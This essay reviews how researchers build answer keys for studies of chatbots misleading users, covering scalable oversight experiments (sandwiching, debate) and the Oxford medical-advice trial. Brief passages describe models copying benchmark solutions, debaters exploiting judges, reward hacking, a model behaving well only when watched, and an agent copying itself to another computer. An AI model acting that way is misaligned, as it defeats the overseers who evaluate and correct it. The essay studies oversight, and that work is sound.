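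METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written. A maintainer's rejection is therefore a poor answer key for a study of false beliefs, since a badly written program can still give the right result.

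The surgeon's program drops patients without a follow-up date. If the tests are too lenient to catch this because every invented patient has a date, the program will pass. The applicant's study will then wrongly count the surgeon as correct when she trusts it.

Even perfect tests can give inflated scores if the model has already seen the solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models solved SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying from a project's recorded history. A chatbot could similarly have memorised published medical exam questions, and it would then make fewer errors in a study that uses them than on questions people bring from their own lives.

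### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can insert errors themselves instead of looking for existing ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to add a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, then describe it as though they had caught it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.

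The person who inserts a bug knows where it is, so this part of the answer key is easy to produce and hard to dispute. The contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a criticism had caught the inserted bug than about whether it had covered every serious problem. But the code might also contain bugs that ChatGPT had written and nobody had noticed, so a program without an inserted bug isn't necessarily correct.

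Planted bugs also differ from the ones models produce. McAleese and colleagues compared them with bugs that contractors had already spotted in ChatGPT's normal output, and found that the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find. The natural bugs were skewed toward ones that are easy to find, because the collection included only bugs that someone had noticed. A study using either kind could misestimate how many natural errors people miss.

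The applicant could take a correct answer about a painkiller and change "every six hours" to "every four hours". She could then measure how many volunteers notice a wrong interval, but not how often a chatbot gives one, because she supplied the error herself. She would also have to tell the volunteers the correct interval before they went home.

### Answers fixed in advance, and later outcomes

Researchers can also avoid judging every answer by writing the question and its correct answer together. For example, a doctor invents a patient with certain symptoms and decides what that patient should do. Each volunteer then plays the patient and asks a chatbot for advice. The doctor's answer depends only on the patient's situation, so it can be used for hundreds of conversations, even if the chatbot replies differently in each one.

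A scenario fails as a test if its facts don't determine its answer, as happened when SWE-bench described one fault and tested for three. The applicant can guard against this by giving the scenario to doctors who didn't write it. If they reach different conclusions, she can add the missing facts or discard the case. Written scenarios also differ from real illness because someone has already chosen which symptoms to mention. A volunteer reads that the pain "spreads to the left arm", but a real patient may not realize that this is worth mentioning.

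Researchers can avoid this artificiality by using real outcomes. If a chatbot calls a mole harmless and a biopsy finds melanoma, the answer was wrong. But researchers may have to wait months for an outcome, and some participants will stop replying in that time. Even laboratory results depend on judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis only 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for borderline cases. In another study they cite, pathologists who saw the same slides again repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline cases.

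Programming outcomes are noisy too. METR asked project maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68%.

An outcome also reflects luck. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday and he feels fine on Monday, the advice may still have been dangerous. To judge advice by outcomes, researchers need many similar patients and need to know how those patients would have fared with different advice.

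### How a faulty key changes the result

A small error rate in the answer key can seriously distort the false approval rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong. Users approve 90% of the right ones (630) and 40% of the wrong ones (120). With a perfect key, the false approval rate is 120 out of 300, or 40%.

Now suppose the key marks 10% of the right answers as wrong. These 70 answers join the 300 that really are wrong, making 370. Users approved 63 of the 70, since they approve right answers 90% of the time, and the study counts those 63 correct judgements as mistakes. This brings the approvals of "wrong" answers to 183 out of 370, a measured rate of about 49%.

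The distortion grows as models improve. The table shows the same calculation for a more accurate chatbot whose users judge its answers the same way.

| | 700 right, 300 wrong | 900 right, 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True false approval rate | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 70 | 90 |
| Measured false approval rate | 183 of 370 (49%) | 121 of 190 (64%) |

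Users spot both chatbots' errors equally well, but the more accurate chatbot looks much more misleading. A funder comparing the two columns could conclude that greater accuracy had made users more gullible, when only the share of bad labels had changed.

The effect is different when the answer key marks wrong answers as right. If this happens to a random 10% of the 300 wrong answers, 30 drop out of the count, including 12 that users approved. The measured rate is then 108 out of 270, which is still 40%. But experts are likely to miss the same subtle errors that users miss. If users approved all 30, the measured rate falls to 90 out of 270, or 33%, and the study understates the problem.

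The overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified would raise a false approval rate, and the lenient ones in SWE-bench Pro could lower it. The applicant can estimate the effect of such errors by having new experts check part of her answer key. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, they will find any that were actually right, but miss wrong answers that were marked right. She should therefore also have them recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

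### When experts disagree

Some questions have no settled answer, and a larger panel won't always produce one. Borgohain and Mariathas mention trials in which clinicians used the same written criteria to diagnose major depression and agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. Researchers can't score a chatbot's diagnosis of depression as simply right or wrong if clinicians agree so little.

One response to disagreement among the experts is to report it. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every expert's verdict instead of combining them into one, so that readers can tell a plain error from an answer that a minority of physicians would give. The applicant could report one false approval rate for answers on which all her experts agreed and another based on the majority's verdict. If the two rates are close, her result doesn't depend much on the disputed cases.

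She could also score the chatbot's calibration. Suppose seven cardiologists out of ten would send a patient to hospital today, and the chatbot says the pain is "almost certainly nothing". The panel's view doesn't prove that the pain is serious, but it is good reason to think the chatbot is too confident. To measure calibration properly, she would collect many answers given with the same confidence and count how many were right, which she can do only once the right answers are known. The share of experts who hold a view is a weak substitute, because ten doctors who learned the same outdated guideline may all be wrong.

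Restricting the claim is often simplest. The applicant could drop the question of whether someone is depressed and ask whether two drugs interact dangerously, if the evidence on that is firm. Or she could make the question about what doctors think. If cardiologists disagree about whether a patient should wait until Monday, a volunteer who leaves the conversation believing they all recommend waiting has a false belief. The applicant should report how many questions she dropped, because a study confined to settled questions doesn't show how chatbots affect people on contested ones.

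### What the user believes

Even a perfect key establishes only whether the answer was right, and the applicant also has to find out what her volunteers believe. An approval rating is an imperfect measure of this, because someone can correctly approve "one tablet up to four times a day" and still think it allows four tablets at once. She would do better to ask "How many tablets can you take at one time?" and compare the reply with the key.

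She needs to ask volunteers the question both before and after the conversation, because some will already hold the false belief. She also needs a comparison group, because people change their answers for other reasons, such as thinking about the question for longer. Suppose she randomly assigns 100 volunteers to a chatbot and 100 to an ordinary web search, and 30 people in each group start with the wrong answer. Afterwards, the number who are wrong has risen to 38 in the chatbot group and fallen to 24 in the search group. Using the chatbot instead of a search therefore left 14 more people in 100 with a false belief.

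For a study of misleading, the number of people who change from a right answer to a wrong one matters more than the total number who end up wrong, because the total stays the same if a chatbot corrects as many people as it misleads. The chatbot might have corrected 10 of the 30 people who began with the wrong answer and misled 18 of the 70 who began with the right one, which would also leave 38 people wrong. If 6 people in the search group also went from right to wrong, only about 12 of the 18 cases can be attributed to using the chatbot instead of search.

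What the study can show depends on the comparison group. Comparing chatbot users with people who receive no help tests whether the chatbot leaves people worse off than they would be on their own. Comparing them with people who use web search tests whether the chatbot is worse than what they might otherwise have used. To test the effect of one false statement, the applicant could give the comparison group the same chatbot reply with that statement corrected.

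The first round of questions may make volunteers more careful. Asking both groups the same questions keeps the comparison fair, but everyone in the study might be more alert than ordinary users. She could skip the first round for some volunteers and see whether their final answers differ from those of the other volunteers.

Measuring people's confidence also takes care. Wen and colleagues warn that their payments didn't reward evaluators for reporting their confidence honestly. In the programming task, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. An evaluator who was only guessing would therefore earn more on average by claiming certainty ($5) than by claiming 75% confidence ($3) or saying they were unsure. The researchers deliberately discouraged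 answers of 50%, and they say the ratings shouldn't be treated as true probabilities.

Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn the most when they report their real confidence. One such rule pays 1 − (p − x)² dollars, where p is the reported confidence that a statement is true, and x is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 70%, but only 70 cents by claiming certainty. Volunteers may not work this out, so the applicant should tell them that honest answers pay best.

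### After release

A company that has released a chatbot usually has no correct answers to check the chatbot's responses against. It can store a conversation about a rash, but nobody tells it what the rash turned out to be. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the NSF workshop, says that monitoring systems in use is limited by "the lack of ground truth at run-time". Users' ratings don't solve this problem, because a user whom the chatbot has misled may still be satisfied.

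Companies could pay doctors to review a sample of conversations, but the doctors would see only what the user typed. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most often when information was missing, and real conversations will often leave out more than the scenarios they judged, which were written for the benchmark.

Language models can review conversations far more cheaply than people can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often these models agreed with experts, and the median was 83%. Agreement varies with what the models are judging. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models checked for harmful replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with a human consensus was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual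 criteria. Agreement can also drop when the material is altered. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, which fell to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

AI graders are better at finding known kinds of error than new ones, because developers check them against answers that people have already settled. If a grader learned the same wrong drug dose as the chatbot, it will mark the chatbot's mistake as correct. A company can use a grader to choose which conversations a pharmacist should read, but the company would still have to survey some users to estimate how many believe something false.

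## Experiments that hold the experts back

The applicant needs volunteers who can't judge a chatbot's answers and specialists who can. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. They have built experiments with the same two groups, but to learn how people could supervise a system that outperforms everyone. They can't test a method on such a system directly, because nobody could tell whether the method had worked.

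Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model already knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method except asking the experts or reading what experts have written. The experts return only at the end, to score the result. The design is known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

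Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, repeat Cotra's medical example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated and debunked findings and a great deal of amateur advice from social media. The question is whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. If a doctor corrected them halfway through, the experiment would test the doctor's knowledge as well as the method.

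Medicine and programming suit sandwiching because it is easy to find people who know less than the model and people who know more, and because people mostly agree on what a good result is. A volunteer who accepts the wrong dose lacked knowledge, but if she and an ethicist disagree about euthanasia, it isn't clear that either of them is the expert. Tests can also do some of the scoring for programs, although both tests and experts make mistakes. Large programs are harder to evaluate. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and a model writes it. The paper points out that reviewing a large codebase takes expertise, and that reviewers can easily confuse a coding fault with a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

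### From recruitment to scoring

Suppose the applicant ran a sandwiching study on drug interactions. It might go like this:

1. Pharmacists write the questions, agree on the answers and lock the answers away.
2. She recruits people without medical training and has them answer some of the questions alone. If a volunteer does as well as the model, she has to leave that person out, because the model has nothing to offer them.
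3. The model answers the questions alone.
4. The volunteers answer a fresh set of questions with the model's help, questioning it however they like and recording their confidence. Nobody tells them whether they are right, so they must decide for themselves when to trust a method.
5. Pharmacists who took no part in the earlier steps answer the same questions, and she scores everyone against the key.

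She needs all four scores. Comparing the assisted volunteers with the unassisted ones shows whether the model helped. Comparing the assisted volunteers with the model alone shows whether they added anything, since volunteers who copied every answer would match the model's score without supervising it. The pharmacists' score shows how much room for improvement is left.

In Cotra's full version, the volunteers would train the model, not just talk to it, until they were satisfied. The experts would then compare the volunteers' model with one trained under expert supervision. If the volunteers' model were worse, the researchers would change the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because a future supervisor may have no expert to point out a failure.

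### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first such experiment in a simplified form. Their volunteers could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the live experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Wen and colleagues later used to study RLHF. Volunteers had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each task had five volunteers, who answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

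| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Volunteers with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the volunteers closed 55% of the gap between their own score and the experts' on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. They also beat the model, so they weren't just copying it. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

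The volunteers' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% to 80%, while accuracy went from 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues also pooled the volunteers' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. The pooled answer reached the maximum confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about 16 of those 84 were wrong. The applicant would care more about those 16 than about the averages. But the assisted and unassisted volunteers answered different questions, so nobody can say how often people gave up a right answer because of the model.

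The experiment was also easier than real supervision. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which helped volunteers learn which tactics worked. They also dropped the best unassisted volunteer from each of the two tasks because both had outscored the model, leaving eight people. The design requires excluding such people, but their absence makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails.

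### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

Bowman and colleagues did not let their unassisted volunteers search the web, but most people with a medical question can search it. If half an hour of searching would answer a question, a volunteer who gets it wrong may only have been in a hurry.

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published a set of questions called GPQA, in which "GP" stands for "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access, spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems that the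 experts themselves identified afterwards.

GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the set came out, which placed it between the two groups, just above the non-experts.

The applicant could borrow the procedure. Before using a medical question, she could give it to a few volunteers with a search engine and half an hour, and keep it only if most of them failed. She would then have to test the questions she kept on new volunteers. Someone guessing among four options is wrong three times in four, so she would have kept some questions because volunteers guessed wrong, not because the questions were hard.

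### Two models arguing

A person chatting with one model has nobody to point out its mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this situation to what oversight researchers call consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers. If one claims that a drug is safe with grapefruit juice, the other can win by citing the warning against taking them together. The proposal assumes that lying successfully is harder than refuting a lie.

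In early trials, short debates did not help judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first success. People filled every role, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, while the judge saw only a question, two possible answers, the arguments and any short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, and the researchers assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

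Judges gave a probability for each answer, and Michael and colleagues scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says "50%" scores −1. Confident mistakes are expensive: giving the right answer only 5% costs more than 4 points. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges would therefore have scored better, on average, by admitting ignorance at the start than by listening to a human consultant. When the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time.

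When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about as accurate with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did get debate between language models to work in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges who could not see the story were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

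They also varied how persuasive the models were. With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The consultant result fits what Wen and colleagues later found when they trained a single model on approval. Having an opponent seems to change how persuasiveness affects accuracy, at least when the opponent can quote the evidence.

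### Missing information and missing skill

In those experiments, the judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge had the same material, so the judge's only disadvantage was in knowledge or reasoning.

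Debate beat consultancy throughout. When an article was hidden from the judges, most did clearly better with debate than alone, though letting them read the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all.

A judge who has not read a story can still understand a sentence from it. Once a debater has produced the right quotation and software has confirmed that it is genuine, the judge has the information she needs. But if the debaters disagree about whether step four of a proof is valid, a judge who can't follow the proof lacks the skill to decide between them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

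Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because the consultant is deliberately wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that consultancy puts judges in conditions that can produce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, which is more like a real chatbot. Judges found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In debates where one side had chosen its own answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

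Debate can help an unskilled judge in some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave model judges full information about programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented on it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mostly by reducing the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge largely stopped checking and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and no people took part.

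The useful criticisms gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. A critic could do the same for the surgeon whose program silently drops patients. "Add a patient with no follow-up date and see whether the total changes" would help her more than "Your code mishandles missing values", because she can do it without reading any code. She could still make a mistake, such as adding the patient to the wrong file. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore depend on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would pass one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. The protection is much weaker if the user makes the same mistake every time.

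### People with opinions of their own

Patients often arrive with a theory about what is wrong with them, whereas people have no strong views about a science-fiction story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 because there were judges who already disagreed about them and labels that experts had checked against journal articles.

The most recent study with human participants is close to what the applicant has in mind, because it measures what people believe before and after reading a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 human judgements over five experiments. Participants picked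 the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The result is encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The low starting point also matters, because people who forgot their first view and guessed again would have risen from 41% to 50% without learning anything. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among participants asked about a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as the benefit carrying over, but the rise was not statistically significant.

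Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Much of the evidence on debate comes from model judges, which are much cheaper than people, so it is awkward that they respond differently. I would give the human experiments more weight on what users come to believe, even though they are smaller.

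All of these studies prompted models to debate instead of training them to. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that trained them. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

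### When no expert is left to score

Sandwiching requires experts who are more capable than the model, and in several fields they are becoming hard to find. Elasky and colleagues list broad knowledge and graduate-level science, with GPQA as the example, among the tasks on which leading models now succeed. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on OpenAI's own clinical test, if it holds up, suggests the same is happening in medicine. Once a model outperforms the experts, a low score may mean that either the model or the experts were wrong, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

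Researchers can delay this by using an older model or by giving a panel of specialists more time. They can also create an artificial expert by hiding a document from the judge, which works no matter how capable the model is. But the expert then differs from the judge in information rather than skill, and debate has helped much less reliably with gaps in skill.

Another answer is to continue practising while experts are available. If one method lets non-experts match experts in medicine, programming and physics, with both weak and strong models, perhaps it will keep working when the experts are gone. This assumes that supervision doesn't change in kind at that point, as it would if, for example, a model had learned to behave well whenever it could tell that an expert would be checking.

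Researchers can also do without experts on some tasks. They can score a program by whether it passes tests, and medical advice by how patients do later. This works only if they can measure the outcomes that matter and keep the model from interfering with the measurement.

Debate, one of the proposed answers, assumes that a judge can follow the decisive point in an argument between two systems that both know far more than she does. Even when a true argument exists, it may be too complicated for her. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

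*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes several other proposals. One is to break a hard judgement into simpler parts that people can supervise and then recombine. This assumes that the task divides cleanly and that small errors don't accumulate. If a judgement has 20 parts, people get each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, they get all 20 right only 54% of the time.

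Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy the supervisor's mistakes. This hope is plausible if the mistakes are random. But if the supervisors all approve the same sort of confident wrong answer, the model has a consistent pattern to learn, and nobody involved knows that it is a mistake.

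AI control is instead meant to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is working against its supervisors. Its protocols depend on people being able to recognise and block the most dangerous actions, even if they can't judge everything the system produces. That may be realistic for a coding agent trying to copy itself to another computer, but it is harder to see what a protocol would block when the only output is a paragraph of medical advice.

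## What happens when non-experts ask for medical help

In the sandwiching experiments, volunteers received written questions that already included the relevant facts. But someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to choose which facts to mention. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

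### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people ask LLMs for medical help. They had 1,298 UK adults imagine having certain symptoms, work out what might be wrong and decide what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

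The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

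Participants had to choose which service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also had to name every condition they considered relevant, and an answer counted as right if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

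| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a chatbot | No more than 34.5% in any group | No more than 44.2% in any group |
| People with their usual sources | More than 40% | About 43% |

Chatbot users were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition (p < 0.001 for each model), though the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on either question. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If 33% of chatbot users named one, then about 46% of the control group did. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the control group's figure as "more than 40 percent".

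The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Even when given the full scenario, the models were right only 56% of the time on average, so perfect communication would still have left many wrong answers.

The scoring may partly explain the gap between people and models in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

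### One headache, described twice

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. His neck is stiff and light hurts his eyes. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke caused by bleeding into the space around the brain.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes two participants' messages to GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light, but left out how suddenly the headache had started. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache, and suggested rest in a dark, quiet room, fluids, an over-the-counter painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and mentioned the same neck and light symptoms.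 GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room because it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Anyone who believed the first reply would underestimate the danger they were in and go and lie down. The reply would have misled them, even though GPT-4o's diagnosis was hedged (they "might" have a migraine).

The participant left out the most important detail but did mention the stiff neck, which *Medical chatbots* (Lumley, 2026) describes as another sign of something very serious. Lumley, a biostatistician, adds that doctors learn which questions to ask people who don't know what is relevant. GPT-4o could have asked when the pain began but didn't.

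Some users try to do the doctor's questioning themselves. In interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), people described recalling what clinicians usually ask, such as when a symptom started and how often it appears, and using those questions as a checklist. This helps only if the person has had a similar consultation before.

### Where the right answers went missing

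Bean and colleagues searched all the conversations and found that the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of them, compared with 95% of the answers the models gave when they had the full scenario. The gap of about 26 percentage points arose because users hadn't supplied the information or the chatbots had misread it.

Participants named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their answers, so about half or more of the chatbots' correct suggestions never made it into an answer. Choosing among the suggestions was hard. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

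To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

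The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

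The Star reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's fault. That seems to overstate the finding. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message was incomplete, but some of those users later supplied the missing information. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

Some participants handled the chatbot well. One, given a scenario about kidney stone pain, reached the right answer after correcting Llama 3's misinterpretation of the symptoms. Another seems to have held back a detail on purpose, then used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. But two participants treated the chatbot like a person when explaining their decisions. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

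### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether such a test would have predicted their result. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

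The examiner has already done the work the participants found difficult. An exam question about a haemorrhage states that the headache was sudden, leaves out most of what doesn't matter and offers a short list of answers. A model can score highly without asking for a missing fact or persuading a worried person to go to hospital.

Simulated patients also hold a conversation, but their results differed from those of real people. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people given the same scenario varied.

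The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing an action, real users of the same chatbot scored only two or three points higher. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated. GPT-4o probably described the symptoms too well, and it wouldn't skim a long reply the way a tired person might. These results are a reason for caution about studies in which language models play the users, including the one by Williams and colleagues on training with user feedback. The researchers tried only one prompt, one model as the patient and ten scenarios, so the results don't show that every simulation must fail.

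### Misled, or poorly informed

In the Oxford experiment, people told to use these chatbots were less likely to name a relevant condition than people told to use their normal sources. Because people were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to what they were told to use. It is less certain that the chatbots misled people, because someone can fail to learn something true without coming to believe something false.

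Suppose a participant reads a reply that lists migraine, meningitis and haemorrhage, and writes down only "migraine". She may have falsely concluded that it was a migraine, or she may have forgotten the rest of the list, but her answer gets the same score either way. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought before the conversation, so nobody can count how many went from a right answer to a wrong one.

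The results on which action people chose don't suggest that chatbots gave more false reassurance than a search engine would. Chatbot users underestimated urgency, but so did the other participants. Even with equal averages, chatbots could have alarmed some people into going to hospital in time and falsely reassured others.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to how well the chatbots had helped them. Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

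The setting was also artificial. Participants earned £2.25 each and had no pain of their own to describe, so they may have taken less care than a real patient would. But they also had a written list of symptoms to copy from and weren't frightened. It is hard to say which matters more.

### Whether people notice wrong medical answers

Other researchers have tested more directly whether people believe false medical answers, by giving them answers known to be right or wrong. Participants in *But it sounded confident* generally recognised accurate advice and often spotted inaccurate advice. They were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or didn't seem dangerous.

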